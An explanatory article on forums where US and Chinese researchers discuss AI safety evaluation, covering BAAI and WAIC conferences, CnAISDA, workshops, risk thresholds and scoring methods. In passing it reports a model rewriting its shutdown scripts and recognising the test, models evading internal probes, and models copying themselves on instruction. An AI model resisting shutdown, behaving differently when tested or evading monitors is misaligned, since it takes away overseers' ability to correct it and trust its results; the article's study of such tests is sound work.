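# Conferences and forums where US and Chinese researchers discuss AI safety evaluation

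## What AI safety evaluation is and where researchers from the two countries meet

AI safety evaluation means testing whether an AI model can do, or tends to do, something dangerous, such as breaking into computer networks, helping a novice develop a biological weapon or resisting its own shutdown. Laboratories in both the United States and China run such tests, mostly on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Their researchers meet mainly at the World AI Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai each July, at the June conference of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), and at safety workshops attached to the large machine-learning conferences. They also talk privately at invitation-only dialogues. Visa refusals, sanctions lists and travel controls keep some researchers from attending.

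### Abilities, tendencies and thresholds

Capability tests measure what a model can do when the tester tries to get its best performance, while propensity tests measure what it tends to do when it has the chance to misbehave, whether or not anyone has asked it to. *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), by the Beijing-based AI safety organisation Concordia AI, contains both. The Chinese company DeepSeek paid for this assessment of its model but had no say in the findings. In the capability tests, the model could help a user find and exploit software vulnerabilities but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. In the propensity tests, it rewrote shutdown scripts in 40% of the relevant cases, and in 12% when extra guardrails were on.

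Each kind of test can give misleading results for a different reason. A model that refuses a hacking exercise looks less capable than it is, so evaluators search their logs for refusals. A model that recognises a test may behave differently than it would in ordinary use. Concordia AI saw frequent signs that the model recognised its shutdown test and advised caution in interpreting the result, so the 40% figure is weak evidence of how the model behaves in ordinary use. Modest capabilities also don't guarantee that a model is safe to release. This model trailed the strongest ones in dangerous capabilities in all five areas tested, but deliberate attacks on its safeguards cut its safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100.

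Developers and governments use thresholds to turn test results into decisions. A red line is a level of danger that a developer or government says an AI system must never cross. An early-warning indicator, which Chinese researchers also call a "yellow line", is a test result set below the red line that shows a model is approaching it. Yang and colleagues proposed the yellow line in *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024) to complement the safety policies of companies such as Anthropic. Under their proposal, models would need only basic testing until they crossed the yellow line, and much more rigorous assurance after that.

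Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-supported laboratory that builds and evaluates models, developed the idea in its *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). A developer may deploy a model in the green zone with routine monitoring. It should add stronger protections and control the release of a model in the yellow zone, and halt development or deployment of one in the red zone. The laboratory tested 18 Chinese, American and European models and put none in the red zone. Most fell in the yellow zone for persuasion and manipulation, and none crossed the yellow line for hacking. The laboratory could not rule out that most belonged in the yellow zone for biology and chemistry. Western writers on company safety policies use "red line" in much the same sense. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes thresholds at which the risk is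 too high for a developer to keep scaling or deploying a system.

### Why evaluators need to compare methods

Two laboratories that agree on a risk threshold can still disagree about whether a model has reached it if they measure differently. Suppose a model succeeds at a hacking task in 10% of attempts. A laboratory that allows one attempt reports a success rate of 10%. Another allows ten independent attempts and counts the task as solved if any of them works. The chance that all ten fail is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so this laboratory reports about 65%. Neither laboratory has made a mistake, but if both had adopted an early-warning indicator of 50%, only the second would raise an alarm.

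A reader cannot convert a one-attempt score into a ten-attempt score without task-by-task records. A one-attempt score of 10% over a whole set of tasks may mean that the model solves each task one time in ten, in which case ten attempts raise the score to about 65%. It may also mean that the model always solves a tenth of the tasks and never solves the rest, in which case the score stays at 10%. The ten-attempt score is more relevant when an attacker can retry unnoticed, and the one-attempt score is more relevant when the first failure would expose the attacker.

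Published results on Cybench, a set of forty hacking exercises, show this with real models. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 22.5% of the tasks when Shanghai AI Laboratory ran it once on each. Anthropic gave the same model ten attempts and reported 35.9%. The extra attempts may not explain the whole gap, because the Shanghai team also ended each run after thirty messages and gave the model only the essential information about each task. The team allowed three answers per run, but this made little difference because 83 of the 90 successes across all models came with the first answer. Switching on step-by-step reasoning raised the share of tasks solved by the Chinese model Qwen-3-32b from 5% to 17.5%.

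Even within one report the rule can change. On GAIA, a test of general assistant skills, Shanghai AI Laboratory allowed five attempts per question.

Cybench no longer distinguishes between the strongest models. According to *Cybench*, an online summary of Anthropic's results, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview scored 100% on single attempts at the 35 tasks that Anthropic runs. Evaluators have to move to harder and longer exercises, where two laboratories can differ in even more ways, through their time limits, tools and budgets.

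### Who does the testing

In the United States, the government's testing body is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. METR, a nonprofit, measures how well AI systems carry out long tasks without human help. University groups build and publish tests, and Shanghai AI Laboratory matched part of its set-up to a test suite from Princeton. AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, test their own models before release and have access to them that few outsiders get.

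China divides the work among more institutions. Shanghai AI Laboratory has come closest to foreign practice. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, published by AI Frontiers, reports that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark noted how far the laboratory's 2025 evaluations had converged with American and British ones. BAAI, a government-backed research institute, evaluates models as well as holding its conference. Since March 2025 it has been on the US Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts exports of US technology to listed foreign organisations. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, tests models for the risks that concern the Chinese government. Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance studies policy and organises international meetings. The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance,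 led by the scientist Zeng Yi, serves as a safety institute for the city. Concordia AI runs a public platform that monitors the risks of frontier models, and hosts a yearly safety forum at WAIC. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) links several of these institutions and represents them abroad.

Chinese companies publish few safety test results. The American research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It found safety results for a specific model in 31 cases, or 3.6%, and only nine of those were available by launch, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The firms may have run tests they kept private. Because so little is published, foreign researchers have more to gain from talking with Chinese evaluators. The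 state has also begun to take a larger part, and work on a safety benchmark was under way by July 2026, as Chen reported in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (2026).

### How CnAISDA came about

Britain and the United States announced the first two government AI safety institutes in November 2023 at the Bletchley Park summit in England, which a Chinese delegation also attended. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, place the first public sign of a Chinese counterpart at the June 2024 BAAI conference, where Max Tegmark, a US-based AI researcher, raised the subject in a panel discussion and several Chinese panellists responded warmly. A month later the Communist Party leadership adopted the goal of an AI safety supervision system. Rival groups in Beijing and Shanghai then put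 themselves forward to be the Chinese institute, and months passed without an official choice.

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes had ten members when it first met, in San Francisco in November 2024. China was not a member, though individual Chinese experts joined some of the sessions, according to DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025). CnAISDA held its launch event on 11 February 2025, alongside the AI Action Summit in Paris. Its eight founding members are Tsinghua University, Peking University, BAAI, Shanghai AI Laboratory, CAICT, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and the China Center for Information Industry Development. Neither the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance nor Concordia AI was a founding member.

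Singer and colleagues argue that by forming a network, the government avoided choosing among competing institutions and kept its options open on regulation. Canada, France and India had also divided the role among existing bodies. The Chinese name does include the word for "network", and it puts "development" before "safety", the reverse of the English order. Its word for safety, *anquan*, also means security. This ambiguity extends to evaluation. The safety assessments in China's 2023 rules on generative AI deal mainly with politically sensitive content, so two researchers discussing "safety evaluation" may mean quite different tests.

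CnAISDA began with no staff or budget of its own, while the British institute had £50 million a year and more than a hundred employees. An official of the National Development and Reform Commission, China's powerful economic planning agency, has confirmed that CnAISDA has government backing, but it has no regulatory authority and cannot demand access to a company's models. AI Frontiers calls it more an engagement platform than a supervision system. Its member institutions do the testing, and each must obtain models for itself. A foreign institute can agree on an agenda with CnAISDA, but a joint test would need the agreement of a specific member and of the company whose model is being tested.

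### Three kinds of meeting

The large public conferences, WAIC and the BAAI conference, bring researchers together with officials and companies. Speakers present frameworks, proposed thresholds and finished results. They rarely have time to go through the settings of a test, so much of the benefit is that evaluators get to know who does this work in the other country and whom to write to afterwards.

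A workshop is a one-day specialist meeting attached to a research conference, usually NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR, the three largest in general machine learning. Reviewers select short papers, many of which their authors present in person as posters. This suits the exchange of methods, software and test questions, since visitors can ask how many attempts a model had or why a run failed. Researchers can also share some of this work without meeting. Shanghai AI Laboratory used Inspect, the British institute's free testing software, and anyone can download the Cybench tasks. Researchers also work together by co-writing papers. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, report that in 2017 China overtook Britain as the leading source of foreign co-authors on American AI safety papers, although most American AI safety papers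 have no foreign author.

Closed-door dialogues are invitation-only discussions whose participants may not be quoted by name. Many are "track II" dialogues, meaning unofficial contacts between private citizens. Concordia AI has counted twelve of these between China and the West, according to ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*. Privacy lets participants discuss where a threshold should lie, or what worries them about their own tests, without committing their employers. These dialogues can be large. More than seventy people attended CnAISDA's dialogue on evaluation during WAIC 2026, according to the Institute for AI International Governance's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026). One subject was mutual recognition, in which each side accepts safety tests carried out by the other. Researchers also visit one another. A Concordia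 AI delegation briefed OpenAI staff in San Francisco in October 2026, according to Maxwell's *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks of Advanced AI* (2026).

Unreleased models and secret test sets are normally not shared in any of the three settings. A company's unreleased model is a trade secret and may be a matter of national security. Shanghai AI Laboratory worked with released models. It ran several of Meta's, which anyone can download, on its own machines, but reached the closed models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google only through the interfaces those companies offer to customers. Evaluators keep some questions secret because a model trained on them will score too well. *Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024) lists two hazards of talking more freely: spreading knowledge of how to build more dangerous systems, and accidentally revealing what one's own side can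 already do.

Bucknall and colleagues consider shared protocols an easier subject for rivals than evaluation. Within evaluation, they see little danger in common software or jointly written benchmarks, but more danger in tests that draw on knowledge of weapons or cyber-attack, or that give a visitor privileged access to a model. They also single out elicitation, which means drawing the best performance from a model, because the same techniques can make a rival's system more capable. Telling a model to "think step by step" began as one such technique, and developers later built it into some products. This limits how fully two laboratories can explain a gap between their scores. They can safely disclose the number of attempts, but one side may not want to share the prompts and tools that raised the success rate of each attempt.

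## Safety joins the programme in Beijing and Shanghai, 2019 to 2024

### The Beijing AI Principles and the first warnings

BAAI opened in November 2018 with support from the Ministry of Science and Technology and the city of Beijing, and it has held its conference every year since 2019. On 25 May 2019 it also released the *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles*, fifteen short statements on the ethics of developing, using and governing AI. Zeng Yi led the drafting. BAAI published the principles with Peking University, Tsinghua University, two institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and an industry league that included Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent, according to Xinhua's *Beijing publishes AI ethical standards, calls for int'l cooperation* (2019).

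Most of the principles concern general matters such as privacy, fairness and employment. One is that developers should keep improving the robustness, reliability and controllability of their systems. Another calls for cooperation to avoid a "malicious AI race". The last encourages continuous research on the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can do, and of superintelligence, which would far surpass people. The principles include making systems easier to audit, but they don't describe a test or set a threshold, and they leave detailed guidelines for later. TechNode (2019) called the document bland on the surface, but thought it moved the global discussion forward.

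Sheehan (2024) recounts in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing* that some of China's leading computer scientists began to speak publicly about extreme risks around 2020. In 2021 Gao Wen, the director of Peng Cheng Laboratory, and Huang Tiejun of BAAI published a paper with five colleagues on the dangers of AGI. They warned that a self-improving system could leave human intelligence far behind, and that the result would be catastrophic unless people took countermeasures. They also discussed how to assess the danger, though not very clearly. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, a critical essay on Huang and two other scientists, points out that the paper recommends evolutionary algorithms for giving machines human values and then, a paragraph later, calls this extremely difficult.

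Gao had unusual access to the leadership. He is the only scientist to have led a Politburo study session on AI. The government began to require evaluations at that time, but for a different purpose. Its first rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes required companies to assess "safety/security", mainly to keep politically sensitive or otherwise unlawful content from spreading.

### The BAAI forum of June 2023

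OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and the next BAAI conference, on 9 and 10 June 2023, gave a full day to safety. The conference still covered other subjects, including chip design, life sciences and self-driving cars. More than 200 scholars and practitioners took part, some online, according to China Policy's *Beijing Academy of AI annual conference*. About a dozen were prominent figures from the United States and Britain. ETCentric's *Altman Calls on China to Participate in Global AI Rulemaking* noted that the Chinese speakers included staff of Huawei and iFlytek, two companies under US sanctions. Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology, gave a keynote speech, and five months later he led the Chinese delegation at Bletchley Park.

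Concordia AI co-hosted and moderated the forum on "AI safety and alignment" on 10 June. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its designers intend. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #1* lists speakers from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind, the University of California, Berkeley, Tsinghua, Peking University and BAAI. LongPort's *2023 Beijing Intelligence Conference* (2023) gives the advance programme, which put OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, first and Geoffrey Hinton last. Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning at the University of Toronto, had recently left Google to warn about AI. The other foreign speakers on the programme were the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, Anthropic's co-founder Christopher Olah and the writer Brian Christian, whose book on alignment was coming out in Chinese. The Chinese speakers included BAAI's chairman, Zhang Hongjiang, and Zhang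 Bo and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua. Yao taught in the United States for three decades and holds the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science.

Altman spoke by video link, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI's CEO Calls on China to Help Shape AI Safety Guidelines* (2023). Russell probably spoke in person, since he had visited Tsinghua the day before (Tsinghua Institute for AI International Governance, I-AIIG, 2023). Knight's *Chinese and US Scientists Are Equally Unsettled by AI* (2023) describes Hinton, Max Tegmark and Meta's chief AI scientist Yann LeCun as present at the conference, but it also counts Altman as an attendee, so it is unclear whether the other three travelled.

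When the speakers discussed testing, they mostly explained why it was hard. Russell said that engineers can show how wing shape and engine power keep an aeroplane in the air, but nobody can do the same for a large language model, because nobody understands what happens inside it or even knows what properties it has. Yao warned listeners not to assume that machines are fair, because their owners may want to change other people's behaviour and can hide that intention in complex programs. Wallstreetcn's *"Turing Award winner" Yao Qizhi talks with Stuart Russell* (2023) reports both remarks. A system with such a hidden intention would be hard to test, because an evaluator who knows only the developer's stated purpose might not look for manipulation.

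Altman wanted international standards for powerful AI and a verifiable way for countries to build trust in one another's AI development. He also suggested "scalable oversight", in which AI systems help people supervise other AI systems. He cited the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear watchdog, as an example of international cooperation on an earlier technology, according to Global Times' *Top scientists call for closer global cooperation in countering AI risks* (2023). Nuclear inspectors can measure uranium, but Russell argued that nobody yet knew what to measure in a language model.

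Huang Tiejun said people knew too little about building safe AI to close the discussion. Hinton worried that highly intelligent systems would learn to control people by deceiving them. If he is right, evaluators can't assume that a model that behaves well in a test will behave well elsewhere. Researchers later faced a related problem when models began to recognise that they were being tested.

Two speakers elsewhere on the programme discussed methods in more detail. Joseph Sifakis, a Turing Award winner known for work on proving computer systems correct, asked how anyone could validate the properties and intentions of a system that nobody can explain. He called a system explainable if people can describe its behaviour with a mathematical model they understand. Tegmark recommended mechanistic interpretability, the study of a neural network's inner workings. He said neuroscientists can record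 only a few neurons at a time, while an AI researcher can examine every artificial neuron and alter any of them. He hoped the field would move from judging whether to trust a system to building one with guarantees. Synced's *Forefront Dialogues With AI Luminaries Sam Altman, Yann LeCun, and Geoffrey Hinton* (2023) summarises both talks.

LeCun did not share the alarm. He said that AI was still far from human intelligence, and that people could control future systems by setting their objectives well. Zhang Hongjiang took a position in between. He told Knight that BAAI had long focused on more immediate risks and would now do more work on alignment, but that "smarter models can actually make things safer".

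At the conference, Huang announced FlagEval, BAAI's open platform for testing models. It graded models on over 600 combinations of more than 30 capabilities, five tasks and four kinds of measure, and contained 84,433 questions. Its three categories were accuracy, efficiency and robustness, so developers could use it to see how well a model worked, but it was not designed to show whether the model could help someone build a weapon.

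### The BAAI conference of June 2024

The next conference ended on 15 June 2024, and this time heads of Chinese AI companies spoke about extreme risks. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2025) summarises the views of four chief executives of leading start-ups. The head of Baichuan Intelligence compared AGI with nuclear bombs in its potential to cause human extinction. Moonshot AI's chief executive raised the possibility of a model with intentions of its own. ModelBest's chief executive was more concerned with what happens when companies put models into robots and release models to ordinary users.

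Only the head of Zhipu AI pointed to a formal promise. A month earlier, at a summit in Seoul, Zhipu had become the first Chinese company to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, in which developers pledged to put safeguards on their large models. The signatories had until the Paris summit of February 2025 to follow up. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Huawei, Tencent and DeepSeek, agreed to similar commitments drawn up by a Chinese industry alliance. The executives' words mattered because a company decides who may test its unreleased models. But Chinese companies later published safety results for few of their models, which suggests that the concern voiced on stage led to little open testing.

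The panel at which Tegmark raised the idea of a Chinese safety institute, as Singer and colleagues recount, was part of the same conference.

### WAIC in July 2024

WAIC, which began in 2018, is much larger than the BAAI conference and is also a trade fair. In 2024 it ran from 4 to 7 July and produced business agreements worth more than 40 billion yuan, or $5.5 billion, according to China Daily's *AI conference points to China's large role* (2024). That year the organisers added "High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance" to its name. At the opening, Premier Li Qiang called for closer cooperation on innovation, a narrower digital divide and joint governance. Officials from more than thirty countries discussed minimum safety requirements at a ministerial round table.

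At the same ceremony, Shanghai's Communist Party secretary, Chen Jining, announced the *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office, 2024). The declaration acknowledges "unprecedented challenges, especially in terms of safety and ethics" and calls for AI that is safe, reliable, controllable and fair. It also calls for preventing the use of AI for hacking or by terrorists. These are two of the dangers evaluators test for, though the declaration is a statement of intent.

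Safety also took a larger share of the ordinary programme. Concordia AI counted 15 forums on safety and governance among the 107 at WAIC 2024 (14%), up from 10 of 133 (about 8%) in 2023. The Zhongguancun Forum in Beijing, however, had no session on safety and governance among its AI forums in either year.

Concordia AI held its own Frontier AI Safety and Governance Forum on 5 July, on safety research, safety testing, safety guidance and international cooperation. Concordia AI (2024) names no speakers from Chinese AI companies, or from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, all three of which had sent people to the Beijing forum the year before. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by several large American developers, sent its director, Chris Meserole.

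Speakers in the research session named several things to test for. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of deep learning, presented an international scientific report on AI safety and called for risk thresholds and early-warning mechanisms. Dawn Song of Berkeley showed how easily attackers can defeat existing safeguards. In the discussion that followed, Yang Yaodong of Peking University was most worried about models that copy or improve themselves, and Song wanted to detect early when agents adopt dangerous subgoals, such as seeking power. Zhang Zhuosheng of Shanghai Jiao Tong University thought evaluators should examine the inside of the model for harmful behaviour. Shao Jing, who led the large-model safety team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, expected the risks to grow most in specialised fields such as the sciences.

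### What the testing session claimed

Meserole advised evaluators to check whether small changes in a question's wording alter a model's answers, think carefully about how much of a test to disclose, test the whole system and not only the model inside it, and examine deliberate attacks as well as normal use. He also advised them to measure marginal risk, the danger a model adds beyond what people can already do. For example, if 30 of 100 novices could complete a hazardous task with a web search and 36 could with the model, the model's marginal contribution would be six people in a hundred.

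Wei Kai of CAICT described the AI Safety Benchmark, which CAICT had launched that April with the industry alliance. He stressed its role in checking red lines and its attention to social ethics. The benchmark covered content, data security and the ethics of science and technology. Some questions were closer to the concerns of foreign evaluators, such as those on hazardous chemicals and on whether a model shows hostility to humanity. Qiao Yu of Shanghai AI Laboratory presented test sets for models that handle both images and text. He said his laboratory was also helping to write a Chinese standard for the process of evaluating generative AI.

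Everyone on the panel agreed that existing tests were inadequate and improvised. Qiao said that researchers still understood little about the risks of large models. Wei argued for independent testers, saying they provide a public good and save companies money. Singapore's chief AI officer, Ruimin He, described a free testing toolkit that his government had shared with industry. Meserole wanted a "shared vocabulary" because evaluators in different countries meant different things by "red-teaming", the practice of attacking a system to find its weaknesses.

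The speakers were describing different tests, though they did not openly disagree. One was a benchmark of questions about ethics and content, which shows what a model is willing to say, and the other was a marginal-risk study, which shows what a person can do with the model's help. Chinese regulators had far more experience with benchmarks. By the end of 2024 they had registered 302 generative AI services, and each developer had to test its model against a bank of questions on topics such as political content and discrimination. Shared terms would have made the difference between the tests clearer, but would not have settled which one to use.

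Other disagreements at WAIC were more explicit. Gao Wen called AGI a distant possibility, while Yao and Zhou Bowen, the new director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, wanted research to shift urgently towards safety. Yao proposed "provably safe" AGI, which was much more than the testing session had offered, because a mathematical proof can cover every input a system might receive and not just the inputs tried in a test. Zhang Linghan, a law professor who sat on a UN advisory body on AI, criticised risk-based governance and said that China was following a values-based approach.

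Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu, suggested that safety should receive 10% of AI research spending, and the legal scholar Ji Weidong supported one-third. The Americans and the Chinese also had different hopes for cooperation. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, thought both countries would gain from sharing good practice in evaluation. Xue Lan of Tsinghua said China was open to working with everyone, but he wanted others to include it in global discussions. On a later panel, Sheehan recommended "safety in parallel", in which experts in each country would compare practices first and a political agreement might come later.

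### The 45-degree law

Zhou Bowen closed the forum by arguing that AI developers should advance safety together with capability, an idea he called the 45-degree law. His colleague Wang Yingchun put the ratio at about one to one. *Towards AI-45° Law*, a paper that Zhou and three colleagues published that December, plots safety against capability. If both improve at the same rate, the path of development is a straight line at 45 degrees. The paper allows some deviation from the line, but Zhou and his colleagues judged that the actual path was far too flat because capability was growing much faster than safety.

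The red lines lie towards the lower right of the graph, where capability is high and safety is low, and the yellow line lies before them. Zhou and his colleagues took the red lines from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a separate invitation-only series that met in Beijing in March 2024. The red lines cover systems that replicate or improve themselves without human approval, seek power, help develop weapons, carry out cyberattacks or deceive people.

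To apply the law, a developer would need a scale for each axis, which the paper's definition does not supply. The choice of scale can decide the result. For example, three generations of a model might make equal gains in capability while the share of attempts that get past their safeguards falls from 16% to 8% to 4%. Measured in percentage points, safety improved by eight and then by four, so it is falling behind capability and the model breaks the law. Measured in halvings of the failure rate, safety improved by one step each time, so the model follows the law.

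A model can improve in safety and capability at the same rate and still fall short of the line where the two are equal. A model that scores 80 for capability and 50 for safety, and gains 10 on both, is still 30 points short on safety. A developer that starts behind on safety therefore has to advance it faster than capability for a while to reach the line.

A single capability score would also hide a lot. Getting better at writing poetry might raise a model's score as much as getting better at designing viruses, but only the second would require new safeguards. If smarter models really are safer in some respects, as Zhang Hongjiang suggested, part of the safety score may rise without any safety work. Zhou called for more balanced investment, and spending is easier to count than capability or safety, but the amount spent on safety does not show how much safer a model has become.

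The yellow and red lines avoid most of these difficulties because each threshold requires measuring only one danger. An evaluator can set a level on a hacking test, for example, without deciding how many points of safety equal a point of capability. Shanghai AI Laboratory later based its risk framework on such thresholds. The 45-degree line remains useful mainly as an argument about priorities.

The paper also groups safety techniques into three layers, which it calls a causal ladder. The first layer trains a model to approximate human values, the second lets people inspect and correct it, and the third has the model reflect on its own decisions. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* questions the grouping because it puts closely related training methods in different layers, and objects that some entries are research goals rather than working techniques. It finds no detailed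 plan for making AGI safe.

### Speeches and technical work

A sceptic could call these forums a series of speeches by a small circle. Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin spoke at both the 2023 BAAI conference and WAIC 2024, and Tegmark spoke at two BAAI conferences in a row. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* considers it plausible that some Chinese experts talk about safety largely to join an international class of far-sighted scientists, but doubts that they are putting on a show for foreigners, because many of the statements were made in Chinese, to Chinese audiences, with no publicity abroad. BAAI's record supports the sceptic's view. Huang Tiejun signed the 2023 open letter that asked for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and he has called for as much investment in handling risks as in development, yet his institute has produced little safety research.

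Technical work grew elsewhere. Concordia AI counted about seven papers a month from Chinese institutions on the safety of frontier AI in 2023, and about 18 a month in 2024. It also listed more than 40 Chinese safety evaluations. Some of this work was under way by the summer of the first forum. In July 2023, a team from Alibaba and Beijing Jiaotong University published CValues, a test of how well Chinese-language models reflect human values. ChatGPT scored higher on safety than the nine Chinese models in the comparison. A Peking University group released free software for training safer language models around the same time.

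These figures are weak evidence that the conferences caused the growth. ChatGPT had given researchers everywhere a reason to work on safety, and the number of papers stayed level through 2024, including after WAIC. Concordia AI, which compiled the figures, also organised the forums. It reported that the number of Chinese groups with a sustained interest in safety rose from 11 to 24 between May and December 2024. But a group qualified once one of its researchers had led three papers, so if papers count from the start of the database in April 2023, the total would rise even if groups published no faster. Most of the papers were about making models behave well and resist attack, which is related to but different from testing for dangerous abilities.

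Shanghai AI Laboratory is the strongest evidence against the sceptic's view. In a report written with several policy advisers and published at WAIC 2024, the lab asked governments to pay for risk-assessment tools and share them internationally as public goods. It later produced much of the best Chinese work on evaluating dangerous capabilities. Zhou described one of its safety projects, SafeWork, as a move from making AI safe to making safe AI, but the project's main model, SafeWork-R1, was trained in much the same way as other developers' models.

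## Safety workshops at machine-learning conferences and the Singapore meeting of April 2025

### How a workshop works

To propose a workshop, a group of researchers sends the conference a subject, a list of speakers and a plan for the day, and the conference makes its choice months in advance. NeurIPS (2026) received 477 proposals for its December 2026 meeting, 454 of them valid, and accepted 102. At least two reviewers assessed each proposal for originality and likely impact, and also considered the organisers, speakers and practical arrangements. The conference wanted a balance of research areas, so proposals on popular subjects faced more competition. It allowed at most eight organisers per workshop, and nobody could join more than two proposals.

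The organisers of an accepted workshop then call for papers and review them quickly. The FAGEN workshop's *Failure Modes in Agentic AI* (2026), a call for papers on how AI agents break down, gave a submission deadline of 11 May and a decision date of 22 May. This left eleven days for review, which takes months at a main conference. ICML's *Statistical Frameworks for Uncertainty in Agentic Systems* (2026) lists typical terms. Papers could run to eight pages and were "non-archival", meaning they do not enter the conference's permanent proceedings and their authors can still publish them elsewhere.

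These terms suit evaluators who want comments on an unfinished test, but they also make a workshop paper weaker evidence than a conference paper. *The AI research space shapes country academic performance* (2026), a study of nearly half a million AI publications, excluded workshop papers because they are easier to get accepted.

The workshops have a few long invited talks, short talks on selected papers, and posters for the rest. The organisers of the FMAI workshop (2026) at ICML planned this format plus a panel discussion, all in person, with remote support only in exceptional cases. Evaluators can learn most at the posters. An eight-page paper rarely has room for the prompts that failed, the tasks the team discarded as broken, or the borderline answers that someone had to grade. A visitor who wants to repeat the test can ask about all of these in ten minutes, while a researcher who stays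 at home gets only the paper and perhaps some recorded talks.

Workshop authors who need a visa may have to pay for registration before they have submitted a paper. ICML advised those who needed a visa for South Korea to register and apply before they knew whether their paper had been accepted, because the visa might otherwise come too late. Those who applied by 17 April had longer to cancel, but FAGEN was still taking submissions more than three weeks after that date. Travel funding is also short. The organisers of the AI4GOOD workshop (2026) told applicants for travel support who had heard nothing to look for funding elsewhere.

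### From Honolulu and Macao to Seoul

Two series of safety workshops started in 2019 at the older general AI conferences: SafeAI at AAAI in Honolulu and AISafety at IJCAI in Macao. Many of their papers applied traditional safety engineering to systems such as self-driving cars. NeurIPS held a workshop on machine-learning safety in 2022, and ICML and ICLR soon held similar events. IJCAI still covers safety, and AIhub's *IJCAI-ECAI 2026 tutorial / workshop round-up part 1* (2026) lists a workshop on a framework for safe AI agents.

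Safety research meanwhile moved into the main programmes. *Whose Safety?* (2026) found that the number of safety papers at the conferences it studied rose from 34 in 2020, or 0.5% of all accepted papers, to 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4%. Nearly all of them appeared at mainstream conferences rather than specialist conferences on AI ethics. A team with a finished evaluation can now publish it in the main programme, so workshops are most useful for unfinished work and new problems without settled methods.

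In 2026 the main new problem was agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. ICML (2026) accepted 44 workshops for 10 and 11 July in Seoul, and several dealt with agents. The organisers of the AgentWild workshop (2026) thought that safety and security research lagged behind companies' deployment of agents. FAGEN's organisers explained that older tests do not carry over to agents because an agent may take hundreds of steps, each of which depends on the ones before it. If an agent makes one mistake in a thousand steps, its chance of completing 500 steps without a mistake is 0.999^500, or about 61%, which a test that scores single answers would not show.

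Some people speak at both these workshops and the conferences in China. Dawn Song, who showed at WAIC in 2024 how easily attackers defeat safeguards, was an announced speaker at the FMAI workshop.

The meeting in Seoul with the clearest link to both countries was the Alignment Workshop run by FAR.AI, a safety research organisation based in California. It took place on 6 July, the day ICML opened, but was not part of the ICML programme. The series usually meets in the same cities as the research conferences, and has been held in New Orleans, Vienna, Singapore and San Diego. FAR.AI's event page lists two people on the programme committee, Kimin Lee of the South Korean university KAIST and Pan Xudong, an AI safety evaluator at Fudan University in Shanghai.

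Pan was already known for testing one of the red lines from the 2024 dialogue in Beijing, that AI systems should not copy themselves without human approval. In *Frontier AI Systems Have Surpassed the Self-Replicating Red Line*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) gave models the tools to run commands on a computer and told them to copy themselves. A trial succeeded if a separate copy was running at the end. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B succeeded in 50% of its trials and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B in 90%. Because the models were following instructions, the result shows that they can copy themselves but is little evidence of whether they would do so without being told. A model trying to leave a company's guarded servers would also face obstacles that this test did not include.

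Nearly 200 people from AI companies, universities, governments and safety organisations attended the Seoul meeting, according to FAR.AI's *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026). Much of the day dealt with weaknesses in current measurements. Evaluators often give a model far less computing power than it has in real use, which can make it look less capable than it is. Allowing one attempt instead of ten can have the same effect. Some models now outperform the experts who grade their answers. Others learn to evade probes, which are tools for finding signs of bad behaviour inside the model. Speakers also presented possible remedies, including filtering training data to build in safeguards, and a proposal for what should trigger a safety review.

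### The Singapore meeting

On 26 April 2025, while ICLR was meeting in Singapore, the Singapore government hosted a separate one-day event, the International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety. More than 100 people from 11 countries met to agree on what safety researchers should work on first, and the result was *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025).

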